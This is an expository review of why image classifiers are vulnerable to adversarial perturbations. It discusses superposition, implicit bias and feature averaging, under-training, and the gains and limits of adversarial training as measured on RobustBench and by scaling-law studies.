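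This is evidence against the strong form of the prediction, but it is not decisive. The four networks still relied on some non-robust features, since they got 38% to 58% of test pictures wrong under AutoAttack. Their training also covered only small changes to photographs, whereas the generated pictures could be anything the generator was able to produce. Adversarial training does not determine where the boundary between lions and race cars should run for pictures unlike those in training. Making a network ignore small changes may even make it ignore differences that matter. Communications of the ACM reports that a team under Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen found completely different images that lead to the same prediction, and that adversarially trained networks seemed more prone to this.

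Reznik and colleagues tested no ordinary networks, so their study can't contradict the weaker prediction that robust networks are more like people than ordinary ones are. Earlier work that they cite compared the two kinds of network on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and people tended to agree with the robust network.

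## Does packing many features into few dimensions cause fragility?

An attacker may easily reverse even a feature that people can see plainly, such as fur, if the network stores it badly. A layer with a few hundred units may have to represent thousands of features. It can do this through superposition, giving each feature a direction that partly overlaps with the others. Small changes to many features can then add up to a large change in one.

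### Three features in two dimensions

A layer with two units turns each picture into two numbers, or a point on a plane. Suppose it has to represent three features: fur, wheels and water. It can give each one an arrow of length 1, with the arrows 120 degrees apart:

fur = (1, 0), wheels = (−0.5, 0.87), water = (−0.5, −0.87).

If a picture contains fur at strength 1 and nothing else, the layer's activity is (1, 0). To read a feature, the network multiplies the activity by that feature's arrow, coordinate by coordinate, and adds the results. The reading is 1 for fur and −0.5 for both wheels and water. The unwanted −0.5 readings are called interference. ReLU units set them to zero, so the final readings are correct.

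Suppose an attacker adds wheels and water at strength 0.4 each. The fur reading falls by 40%, to 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6, although the attacker didn't change the fur. The wheels and water readings are each −0.5 + 0.4 − 0.2 = −0.3, which the ReLU units set to zero, so neither added feature appears in the output.

With more features, each push can be smaller. If the target overlaps with m other features by amounts ε_1 to ε_m, and the attacker activates them by δ_1 to δ_m, the target's reading changes by

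δ_1 · ε_1 + δ_2 · ε_2 + … + δ_m · ε_m.

For example, activating 100 features by 0.05 each, when each overlaps with the target by 0.1, changes the reading by 0.5.

Gorton and Lewis write that an attacker can make this sum arbitrarily large, subject to the limit on the perturbation, which matters a lot. If n features have arrows of length 1 spread evenly over d dimensions, a perturbation of a given L2 length (measured in feature strengths) can change a reading by at most √(n/d) times as much as it could without overlap. The factor is 1.2 for three features in two dimensions and 2.2 for 100 features in 20. A factor of ten would require 100 features per dimension, unless the effect builds up from layer to layer, as Gorton and Lewis suggest it does.

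### Why a network would accept interference

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network stored only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, in a pentagon.

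Rare features are seldom active together, so they seldom interfere, and the network gains more from storing them than it loses. Large layers can also hold far more features than they have dimensions, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But this arrangement relies on natural pictures activating few features at once, and an attacker can activate combinations that never occur in those pictures.

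Elhage and colleagues first linked superposition to adversarial examples. In their toy models, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition appeared, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. They hesitated to speculate about how much of the fragility of real networks superposition explains.

### Changing superposition in toy models

Gorton and Lewis took up the question with toy networks that squeeze 100 features into 20 hidden units and then try to rebuild all 100. They trained 30 networks, varying how often each feature was present, from always to 10% of the time. Rarer features led to more superposition, which they measured in features per dimension. This is the sum of the squared lengths of the features' arrows, divided by the number of hidden units. (Their printed formula divides by the number of features, presumably by mistake, since the result could then hardly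 exceed 1.)

Each input was perturbed by 10% of the average input length, in the direction that most increased the network's error in rebuilding it. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, though vulnerability dipped when the features formed opposite pairs.

Making features rarer changes the data as well as the superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in the data should work against their result, because fewer ReLU units pass on a perturbation when fewer features are active. They also varied superposition while keeping the data the same, by training some networks on an equal mix of clean and perturbed inputs. This adversarial training made the networks less vulnerable and reduced superposition. In the pair of networks they examined most closely, adversarial training roughly halved the average interference. Perturbed inputs activated many interfering features in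 the ordinary network but only a few in the robust one.

These toy networks reconstruct their inputs instead of classifying them, so they have no decision boundary. A perturbation that increases reconstruction error would not necessarily change a classifier's answer.

### Looking for superposition in ResNet18

For ResNet18, Gorton and Lewis relied on their indirect measure, which is how accurately a second network (a sparse autoencoder) can rebuild the first one's activity from a few features at a time. This should be harder when the first network packs more features together. They compared versions of ResNet18 trained against L2 perturbations of up to 0, 1, 3 and 5, using autoencoders limited to 8, 16 or 32 features at a time. At each limit, the autoencoders rebuilt the activity of the more robust networks more accurately.

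Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they have no other hypothesis for it. But adversarial training may make a network drop fragile patterns. Its activity would then vary in fewer ways and be easier to reconstruct, however much the remaining features overlap. Superposition might also fall, since the network has less to store, but the robustness would come from dropping the fragile patterns. Telling these explanations apart would require changing superposition directly in a real network, which Gorton and Lewis could not do.

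They also counted the active autoencoder features. In the last stage of ResNet18, an average of 126 were active for clean pictures, 128 for pictures perturbed by FGSM and 351 for pictures perturbed by PGD. This fits the idea that PGD works by activating many interfering features. But any unusual activity might take more features to rebuild. The count for random perturbations that change the activity by the same amount would help distinguish these explanations.

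Networks can become more robust to corruptions without an obvious change in their features. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a vision transformer on blurred pictures, which raised its accuracy on new blurred pictures from 64.9% to as much as 75.3%. Blurring a picture still changed the model's autoencoder features about as much as before. Despite its title, the study used blur and noise, not adversarial perturbations, so it doesn't contradict the ResNet18 result.

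### Predicting the best attack

Stevinson and colleagues studied toy networks that do classify. Each input is a list of numbers that count as evidence for k classes, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. The network compresses the list into m numbers, where m is less than k, then computes a score for each class. Anyone can recompute the correct class after a perturbation, so it is clear which errors are adversarial.

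Let v_i be the direction in which input i moves the m internal numbers, and w_c the direction along which the network reads the evidence for class c. To change the answer from class a to class b, an attacker has to raise b's score relative to a's. Increasing input i by one unit raises the difference by v_i · (w_b − w_a). The best perturbation of a given L2 length therefore changes every input in proportion to this product:

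δ_i ∝ v_i · (w_b − w_a).

A network's fragility depends on how its features are arranged, as well as on how many are packed into each dimension. Suppose a network represents three classes in two dimensions. Each class has one input and one direction, and the network uses that direction both to write the input and to read the class's score. Class 1 is at (1, 0) and class 2 is at (0, 1). If class 3 is halfway between them at (0.71, 0.71), the best attack from class 1 to class 2 changes the three inputs in the proportions −1, +1 and 0. If class 3 is at (0.71, −0.71) instead, the proportions are −1, +1 and −1.41. This second attack changes the input for class 3 the most, although the scores for classes 1 and 2 should not depend on that input. It also moves the difference between those two scores 1.41 times as far as an attack of the same length on the first network, so the second network is more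 fragile.

PGD's perturbations pointed in nearly the direction the formula predicted. Their cosine similarity with the predicted perturbation, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with zero for random directions.

The match is weaker evidence for superposition than it seems. The toy network is linear, so the formula is the gradient of the difference between two scores. PGD follows gradients, so its perturbation should nearly match the formula's even in a network with no superposition. A version with ReLU units at the output gave similar results, but its compression step was still linear.

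The better evidence comes from varying the amount of superposition. When the network had one dimension per class, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. The table shows how robust accuracy changed as Stevinson and colleagues packed in more classes.

| Size of the narrow layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
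| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The number of classes can't explain the fall in robustness by itself. More classes do mean more possible wrong answers, and Li and colleagues had found that robustness falls as the number of classes grows. But a network with ten classes in five dimensions had a robust accuracy of 87.2%, while one with eight classes in two dimensions had 11.1%. This is good support for Stevinson and colleagues' claim that superposition is sufficient to make a network fragile, at least in a small linear one.

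### Why perturbations would transfer

The same experiments offer an explanation of why attacks transfer between networks. Interference does the most harm between features that are often active together, so training should arrange those features to limit it. Stevinson and colleagues predicted that strong correlations in the data would allow few arrangements, so networks with different random starting weights would end up with similar ones.

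They tested this with three kinds of data:

- When all the inputs were independent, the arrangement varied between training runs, and only 5% of attacks transferred from one network to another.
- When classes came in pairs whose inputs were active together, 33% transferred.
- When the classes formed a circle, with neighbours often active together, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% transferred.

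The attack is the same even if one network's arrangement is a rotated copy of another's, because the formula depends only on the products between directions. The networks behind the 5% figure had the same kind of data and the same amount of packing, so neither is enough for transfer without a shared arrangement.

This could also explain why Li, Wang and colleagues found that perturbations transfer poorly between networks trained with and without labels. Different training methods might arrange the same features differently. Testing this would require measuring the arrangements.

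### Vision transformers

Stevinson and colleagues tested the account on images, using their vision transformers with a narrow layer before the output. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the width of this layer ranged from two to ten. One perturbation that changed the model's answer from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as predicted from the overlaps between the class directions. For classes other than the original and the target, the correlation between predicted and actual effects on the scores was 0.89 at a width of two and 0.16 at a width of ten. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the correlation was 0.61 at a width of 20 and 0.34 at a width of 100.

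Some of this correlation is unavoidable because, at a width of two, the network computes all ten scores from the same two numbers. Changing one score therefore nearly always changes others, in a pattern set by the overlaps. The result helps predict an attack's side effects, but it doesn't show whether the overlaps made the attack easier.

Robust accuracy tests the theory more directly, and the results count against it. The average overlap between class directions fell from 0.61 in the narrowest layer to 0.12 in the widest, but accuracy under PGD barely rose, and as a share of clean accuracy it fell from 20% to 15%. Giving each class its own dimension stopped every attack in the toy network but hardly helped in the vision transformer. Overlap between classes in the final layer therefore can't be the main cause of these networks' fragility. Overlap between features in earlier layers might be,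 but these experiments didn't control it.

Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers without the narrow layer and increased the weight decay, a standard penalty. The number of dimensions needed to account for 95% of the variation in the network's activity fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between predicted and actual effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They suggest that weight decay may make networks more vulnerable. Melamed and colleagues' mechanism implies the opposite, because weight decay shrinks the leftover starting weights that an attacker can use. Both effects could be real, and measuring robust accuracy at each level of weight decay would show which is larger.

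Stevinson and colleagues also started from a vision transformer already trained on ImageNet, which reached nearly 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its class directions were about equally spaced, but their order varied between runs. If perturbations transfer because networks share an arrangement of class directions, they should transfer poorly between networks from different runs. Measuring transfer between these networks would test that explanation.

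### Are the neurons clean after all?

Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what the parts of a network do, found that many single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The idea of superposition became popular because it explained why. If a network has more features than neurons, some neurons have to help represent several features.

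In late 2026, several researchers disputed that networks mix features so heavily. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron in a language model contributed two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled.

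These findings bear only indirectly on adversarial examples. They concern how neurons respond to ordinary inputs, mostly in language models, while the superposition account of fragility depends on what happens when an attacker activates unusual combinations. Clean neurons also don't rule out overlapping directions. ResNet18 computes its scores for ImageNet's 1,000 classes from only 512 numbers, and 1,000 directions can't all be perpendicular in 512 dimensions.

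Superposition may also occur in some parts of a network and not in others. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream, the shared channel through which a transformer's layers pass information, but not in the neurons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that most neurons in another language model have either a single role or one that matters far more than the rest, though some mix several. Owen Lewis worked on both this paper and the superposition account of adversarial examples.

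Cammarata's work on InceptionV1, an older image classifier, is more relevant to fragility. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. After changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were. Cammarata attributes the original confusion to architectural faults and weak tools, and now thinks that the circuit first used to introduce superposition was misread. No later layer uses the combination of dog neurons that seemed to store a car feature for later layers to recover.

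Running AutoAttack on both versions of InceptionV1 could help show whether tangled neurons cause fragility. If it fooled both equally easily, the tangled neurons in the original probably weren't what made it fragile. If the newer version were harder to fool, researchers would still need to measure the overlap between its features, since the architectural changes could have helped in other ways.

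## Does ordinary training steer networks to fragile boundaries?

Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier exists for data whose classes are compact and well separated, but their proof gives no practical way to find one. A large network can usually fit its training pictures with many settings of its weights. If some of those settings put the boundary far from the pictures, we need to know why gradient descent, which ordinary training uses to lower the loss step by step, leads to settings that put it close.

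The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) suggests that the cause is implicit bias, a training method's tendency to reach certain solutions among the many that fit the data, even though nobody specified them. Researchers began studying implicit bias mainly to explain why networks do well on new data. For small networks and simple data, they can now prove that it also makes networks fragile.

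### Small weights and distant boundaries

Take two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and a network N whose answer is the sign of a single score. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, start from a theorem by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky about what happens after such a network has fitted all its training examples. If training continues indefinitely in tiny steps, the weights keep growing, but their proportions settle down. They approach a point that meets the first-order conditions for solving this problem:

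minimise ½ · ||θ||², subject to y_i · N(x_i) ≥ 1 for every training example x_i,

where θ is the list of all the weights. In other words, training favours the smallest weights that still give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side.

This bias helps a linear classifier because, at a given score, the smallest weights give the most distant boundary. In a two-layer network, keeping the weights small can conflict with keeping the boundary distant.

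Vardi and colleagues show this with d training examples in d dimensions. Each example has a single non-zero value, of size √d, in a different position. Half are labelled +1 and half −1. For d = 3,072, as in CIFAR-10, the non-zero value is 55.4. Two networks fit these examples, each with one ReLU unit per example:

- With thresholds, the unit for example x_j computes 2 · (x_j · x)/d − 1. This is 1 for its own example and −1 for every other, and ReLU turns the −1 into 0.
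- Without thresholds, the unit computes (x_j · x)/d. This is 1 for its own example and exactly 0 for every other.

Both networks give every example a score of exactly 1 on the correct side. The network without thresholds has smaller weights, so it is the better solution to the minimisation problem. But an L2 change of length 2.8 can take its score from 1 to −1, whereas the network with thresholds withstands any change shorter than 27.7. In the network without thresholds, each example leaves the other units on the point of switching on, so an attacker can add a little of all 1,536 examples of the opposite class at once. Each of their units then changes the score by only 0.0013, which adds up to a change of 2.

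### The same perturbation for every example

Vardi and colleagues' theorem covers m training examples of length √d that are nearly perpendicular to each other, with a substantial share in each class. For such data, there is a two-layer network that withstands input changes of length about √d/4. But for every two-layer network that meets the conditions of the minimisation problem, a change of length at most a constant times √(d/m) is enough to flip the answer on every training example. This holds for any number of units and any random start.

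The harmful perturbation is a multiple of

y_1 · x_1 + y_2 · x_2 + … + y_m · x_m,

which is the sum of the examples in one class minus the sum of those in the other. Apart from its sign, it is the same for every example, so the theorem predicts universal perturbations. It also depends only on the data, so it works on every network that training could produce. This explains transfer, which Melamed and colleagues' mechanism could not do.

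But the theorem covers very few examples. In 3,072 dimensions, it allows at most 1,024 if they are exactly perpendicular and only about eight if they point in random directions, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures. Experiments suggest that this limit comes from the proof rather than from the networks. Vardi and colleagues trained networks on up to d^1.5 random points in d dimensions, with d between 100 and 1,000. One short perturbation changed the answer for all the points with nearly the lowest score, which were at least 92% of the points. Networks with 100 and 8,000 units were about equally fragile. But the labels were random, so the networks couldn't learn anything that would apply to new points.

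*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to new examples. The data form k clusters with nearly perpendicular centres of length √d, and all the examples in a cluster share a label. The paper proves that the trained network classifies new examples correctly with high probability, but that a change of order √(d/k) reverses its classification of nearly all of them. A network with one unit per cluster, each with a threshold, withstands changes of √d/8. If the clusters are tight, copying the label of the nearest training example is also far more robust than using the trained network.

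The conditions are again strict. In 3,072 dimensions, they allow at most nine clusters, even if the centres are exactly perpendicular and 78 apart and each cluster has a radius of only about 1. If the radius is about √d, the conditions hold only above roughly 1.4 million dimensions.

### Feature averaging

These theorems don't describe what individual units learn. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, conjectured that each ReLU unit comes to point towards the average of all the cluster centres in one class. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved this for a similar setting and named the effect feature averaging.

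Suppose there are 100 clusters, 50 of animals and 50 of vehicles, whose centres are perpendicular vectors of length 1. The averaging network adds up how far an input extends along each animal centre, does the same for the vehicle centres, and subtracts the second total from the first. An input at the cat centre scores 1 − 0 = 1. Moving it by −0.01 along every animal centre and by +0.01 along every vehicle centre lowers the animal total to 0.5 and raises the vehicle total to 0.5, which puts the input on the boundary. This change has length only 0.1, although the nearest vehicle centre is 1.41 away.

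A network that keeps the clusters separate can tolerate much larger changes. If it cubes the extent along each centre before adding them up, the same change lowers the score only from 1 to 0.97, because the cube of 0.01 is negligible. The nearest error is then 0.71 away, halfway to a vehicle centre. In general, Min and Vidal put the critical distance at 1/√K for a network that averages over K clusters and at 0.71 for one that keeps them separate, regardless of K.

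Averaging comes from how units turn early in training, while their weights are still small. Every example that activates an ordinary ReLU unit pulls its direction with equal force, so the unit turns towards their average. Min and Vidal changed the unit so that its output also depends on the angle between its weights and the input. For an input of length 1, the changed unit multiplies the ordinary ReLU output by cos^(p−1) of that angle, so p = 1 gives the ordinary unit. With p = 3, a cluster whose cosine with the unit's weights is 0.6 pulls nine times as hard as one whose cosine is 0.2, so the unit tends to settle on a single cluster.

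Min and Vidal proved only part of this, for the early phase of training on the cluster centres. In simulations with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, the trained networks closely matched both predictions. They then trained networks to tell odd digits from even ones in MNIST. Raising p made the networks more robust to a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and slightly more accurate on clean digits. But the units did not learn individual digits, so something other than the predicted separation of clusters must have helped. Min and Vidal suggest it helped that the hidden activity varied in more directions.

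### Training with finer labels

If training averages clusters because they share a label, giving each cluster its own label should stop the averaging. Li, Pan and colleagues prove that it does in their setting. Each unit of a network trained to predict the cluster learns one direction. When the network's predictions are combined back into two classes, it withstands changes of order √d, which is the best possible up to a constant.

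Finer labels don't guarantee this outcome. Li, Pan and colleagues also construct a network that identifies nearly every cluster correctly while each unit still contains the sum of its class's centres, and this network is as fragile as the averaging one. However, gradient descent doesn't produce it. With the same data and training method, implicit bias is therefore harmful when labels are coarse and helpful when they are fine.

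In a test on photographs, the first five CIFAR-10 classes formed one group and the last five another. One ResNet18 was trained on the two group labels and another on the ten original labels, and both were tested on identifying the group. The network trained on ten labels was more robust as the L2 limit rose, and the same was true for odd and even digits in MNIST. Li, Fan and colleagues had earlier found that robustness falls as the number of classes grows, but they counted every confusion between classes as an error. Here, mistaking a cat for a deer does not count as an error because both are in the same group.

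The attack was standard PGD, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. A bigger problem for practical use is that the more robust network was an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and a change of 0.5 fools such networks on every picture. ImageNet networks train on 1,000 fairly specific labels and are fragile too, so labels might have to be much finer, perhaps covering the parts of objects. Li, Pan and colleagues cite studies in which labelling parts improved robustness.

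### From clusters to photographs

Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) object in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* that the perturbations in Frei and colleagues' theorem are large enough for people to see. The theorem shows that a trained network is much less robust than it could be, but not that a tiny change can fool it.

In the cluster example, which gives only a rough estimate, the perturbation with 100 clusters is 10% of the length of an example. A CIFAR-10 picture has a length of about 14 after subtracting the average brightness (assuming a standard deviation of 0.25 per value), and a change of length 0.1, or 0.7% of that, fools an ordinary network on nearly half of all pictures. To bring the boundary that close, a network would have to average about 19,000 perpendicular clusters, but CIFAR-10 pictures have 3,072 dimensions, so at most 3,072 clusters can be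 perpendicular. Averaging over clusters of pixel values therefore can't be the whole explanation.

Averaging could still happen in a network's later layers, after the earlier ones have amplified small changes to the pixels. Li, Pan and colleagues' direct evidence of averaging on CIFAR-10 comes from those later layers. They took a ResNet18 already trained on the ten classes, kept its internal features, and trained a small ReLU network on top of them. The small network's units averaged over the classes in each group when it was trained with two labels, but separated the classes when it was trained with ten. However, the trained ResNet18 had already sorted the pictures into clusters, so this set-up resembles the theorem's by design. The experiment also doesn't explain why the earlier layers amplify tiny changes.

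The theorems show that fragility can arise without overfitting and even when robust solutions exist, at least in two-layer networks. Adding units or collecting more examples from the same clusters would therefore not help. Implicit bias still matters when training aims at robustness. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) found in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* that the optimisation method and the architecture can both significantly affect how robust an adversarially trained model is.

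### Does training stop too soon?

Haldar and colleagues attribute fragile boundaries to unfinished training rather than to the solution that training would eventually reach. Suppose a network has to tell birds from insects by wing length, which varies a lot, and by whether the animal has a beak, which varies much less. Wing length separates most of the animals, but a few insects have longer wings than a hummingbird, so a perfect classifier also needs the beak.

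Gradient descent learns wing length quickly and the beak slowly. Its step size must be small enough for the direction in which the loss curves most, which is the direction in which the data vary most. That makes it far too small for the other direction. For logistic regression and two-layer linear networks, Haldar and colleagues prove that the number of steps needed in the low-variance direction grows with the square of the ratio between the two spreads. If wing length has 100 times the spread of the beak feature, learning to use the beak takes about 10,000 times as many steps. The loss gets close to zero long before then, so training appears to have finished while the boundary still passes very near some of the training examples it separates. This problem would not arise if wing length alone separated the classes.

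This is nearly the reverse of the non-robust features account, in which networks are fragile because they rely too much on directions with little variation. Which account applies depends on how far apart the classes are in those directions. Using a large difference, such as a beak, moves the boundary away from both classes, but learning to make full use of a tiny one, such as one or two steps of brightness, brings the boundary closer, much as happened with Tanay and Griffin's rescaled digits.

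Haldar and colleagues predicted that much longer training would make networks more robust, and that second-order optimisation, which adapts the step to the curvature in each direction, would do so faster. They trained small convolutional networks only on clean images and attacked them with PGD perturbations bounded in the L-infinity norm. The figures below are approximate.

| Collection | Training | Limit | Accuracy under PGD |
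|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Second-order, 1,000 passes | 0.3 | 80% |
| FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) | Second-order, 1,000 passes | 0.3 | 40% |
| CIFAR-10 | First-order, 4,000 passes | 8/255 | 60% |

For comparison, they cite 3.5% for ordinary training on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, they cite 0% for ordinary training and 47% for an adversarially trained network, so clean training would have beaten a method designed to make networks robust.

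Networks with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activity to a standard range during training, did not improve at all. Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues had already found that it reduces robustness, in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019). Haldar and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation steers training towards a boundary about equally far from all the examples, instead of one as far as possible from the nearest one.

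These accuracies are probably much too high, because the attack was weak. At 8/255, PGD took only four steps of 2/255 from a single start, just enough to reach the limit if every step went the same way. The 2024 preprint reports no AutoAttack results. Long training may also have made the scores so large that PGD had no usable gradient. The theorem that Vardi and colleagues start from implies that the weights, and therefore the scores, keep growing after the network has fitted its examples. Their gradients became so small that they had to keep raising the learning rate, and their networks remained fragile at a loss below 10⁻³⁰. They could show this fragility because they already knew a harmful direction and didn't need a gradient to find it.

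Vanishing gradients might explain the result for batch normalisation. Rescaling the activity in the earlier layers leaves fewer ways for the scores to grow, so PGD would keep a usable gradient and continue to find errors. A flat loss around a picture doesn't guarantee robustness either. *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter et al., 2026) reports that adversarial examples often lie in large, flat regions where the network is confidently wrong.

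The 2026 journal version, *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence*, still claims that longer training and second-order optimisation significantly improve robustness. A simple check would be to divide the trained networks' scores by a large constant and rerun PGD with more steps, followed by AutoAttack. If even half of the 60% on CIFAR-10 remained, builders could make networks more robust without choosing in advance which perturbations to train against.

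## How robust has adversarial training made models, and at what cost?

Adversarial training requires builders to choose the perturbations in advance, but it has a much longer track record against strong attacks than any method that uses only clean images. Even against the chosen perturbations, the best networks still fail often. Training them takes more computing and data, and usually lowers accuracy on clean images somewhat.

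### The objective and one training step

Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal of adversarial training as a single problem:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ is the network's weights, x is a picture, y is its label and L is the loss. S is the set of permitted changes, for example those that shift no pixel value by more than 8/255. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. If the whole expression were close to zero, practically no permitted change could fool the network, whatever method an attacker used.

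One training step for their CIFAR-10 network goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of labelled pictures.
2. Perturb each picture with seven PGD steps of 2/255, within the limit of 8/255.
3. Compute the average loss on the perturbed pictures, with their original labels, and its gradient with respect to the weights.
4. Move the weights a small step against that gradient and go on to the next batch.

The worst perturbation depends on the weights, but the third step can ignore how it shifts when the weights change. Danskin's theorem shows that, for a smooth loss, the gradient of the maximum loss is the gradient at the worst perturbation, treated as fixed. Networks with ReLU units are not smooth, and PGD finds the worst perturbation only approximately, but in practice the loss on perturbed pictures fell steadily.

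The resulting network classified 87.3% of clean test pictures correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. With ordinary training, the same architecture classified 95.2% of clean pictures correctly. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained against large FGSM perturbations learned to recognise that narrow set of perturbations and were not robust to PGD. They also found that very small networks trained against PGD assigned every picture to the same class, although ordinary training made them accurate.

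TRADES, a popular variant, comes from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* by Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019). They split the errors under attack into two groups: pictures that the network gets wrong anyway, and pictures that it gets right but that lie too close to the boundary. TRADES has a term for each group:

average of [ L(θ, x, y) + β · maximum over δ of the divergence between f(x) and f(x + δ) ],

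where f gives the network's probabilities and the divergence measures how much they differ. The first term rewards correct answers on clean pictures. The second rewards giving the same answer after a perturbation, whether or not it is correct. Raising β puts more weight on robustness.

### Where the leaderboard stands

On RobustBench, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network classifies 94.78% of clean images correctly, and 0% under attack at 8/255. The table shows the most robust entry from each year. The data come from the RobustBench project (Croce and colleagues), except for the 2018 entry, which comes from a copy of the leaderboard that the security researcher Nicholas Carlini used in 2024.

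| Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Additional training pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | None |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% | Yes |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% | Yes |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% | Yes |
| 2022 | 91.58% | 65.79% | Yes |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 50 million synthetic |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | Hundreds of millions, synthetic |

The 2018 entry is Mądry and colleagues' method, and the 2023 entry is Peng and colleagues' network, which has a modified architecture. Robust accuracy rose by about 22 points in the first two years and by only 8 in the next four. In July 2026, the leaderboard still had no model newer than 2024, according to *VanillaBench*.

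Sources differ on which model ranks first. *MeanSparse* (2024) modifies a trained network by removing small variations in its internal features around their averages. *VanillaBench* ranks a network modified this way first, with 75.28% robust accuracy, but RobustBench's data give it 73.10%, below the 73.71% of an unmodified network with the same architecture. The figures probably differ because *VanillaBench* uses AutoAttack scores, whereas RobustBench aims to report the best-known robust accuracy, which can come from an attack designed for the particular defence.

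MeanSparse reports a gain even under such an attack on a ResNet-18, from 51.56% to between 53.56% and 55.26%. But in all six comparisons that the leaderboard data allow, the network with the extra step is less robust than the best network of the same architecture without it. Most of the apparent gain on the leaderboard therefore seems to come from making the search harder rather than from moving the boundary.

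For ImageNet, where the limit is 4/255, the best entry in the copy of the table in RobustBench's package has a clean accuracy of 78.62% and a robust accuracy of 59.68%. An ordinary ResNet-50 scores 76.52% and 0%. That copy lacks a much better result from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), in which Wang, Li and colleagues trained a giant vision transformer on DataComp-1B, a collection of over a billion web pictures, mostly at low resolution to save computing. The model reached 83.9% on clean pictures and 71.0% under L-infinity attacks. The paper reports a margin of 11.4 points over the previous record, which matches the leaderboard's best entries at the time, so the limit was evidently also 4/255.

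### Would more computing solve it?

The 73.71% on CIFAR-10 came out of an attempt to predict how far adversarial training could go. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained eight sizes of WideResNet, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures. The pictures came from seven generators of different quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

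loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training pictures. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. B and E depend on the quality of the synthetic pictures, which the team measured with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a score that is 0 when synthetic pictures match real ones statistically. The fitted formula also predicted the losses for two generators that the team had left out of the fitting.

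With good synthetic images, the formula implies that N and D should increase at about the same rate, so ten times as much compute calls for a network about three times as large and about three times as many images. Earlier record holders had used networks too large for their data. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network of 79 million weights with the same training budget as a previous record holder of 267 million, and gained about one percentage point of robust accuracy.

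The formula also predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited computing and perfect synthetic data. Reaching human performance, estimated at about the same level, would take some 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 leading chips of the time. The study's best network had used a little over 10^21 operations.

To test whether the ceiling was real, three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 adversarial pictures that had fooled the best network. The people got about 64% of them right on average, and GPT-4 got 44%. If the people also got right the 7,371 pictures that the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. The team judged 727 pictures invalid, meaning that they no longer clearly showed an object of the labelled class. Most of the people made the same mistake as the network on 39%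 of these. Without the invalid pictures, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49% and the people's would be 96.46%.

This is good evidence that a change of 8/255 can alter what a person sees in a 32 × 32 picture, which undermines the usual assumption that the true label stays the same. The match between the two figures near 90% is less convincing, because some of the pictures were hard to begin with. People's accuracy was about 25 points higher on the unaltered versions, but they still got roughly 300 pictures wrong, so about 3 of the 9.5 points of human error did not come from the attack. The human figure also depends on which network the attacker used, since perturbations made for robust networks fool people more than those made for ordinary ones.

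The predicted ceiling is an extrapolation over nine orders of magnitude from one family of networks and one training method. A better method could have a different E, so the formula does not show that perfect robustness is impossible for every network. But it is a strong argument against simply scaling up the existing recipe on CIFAR-10.

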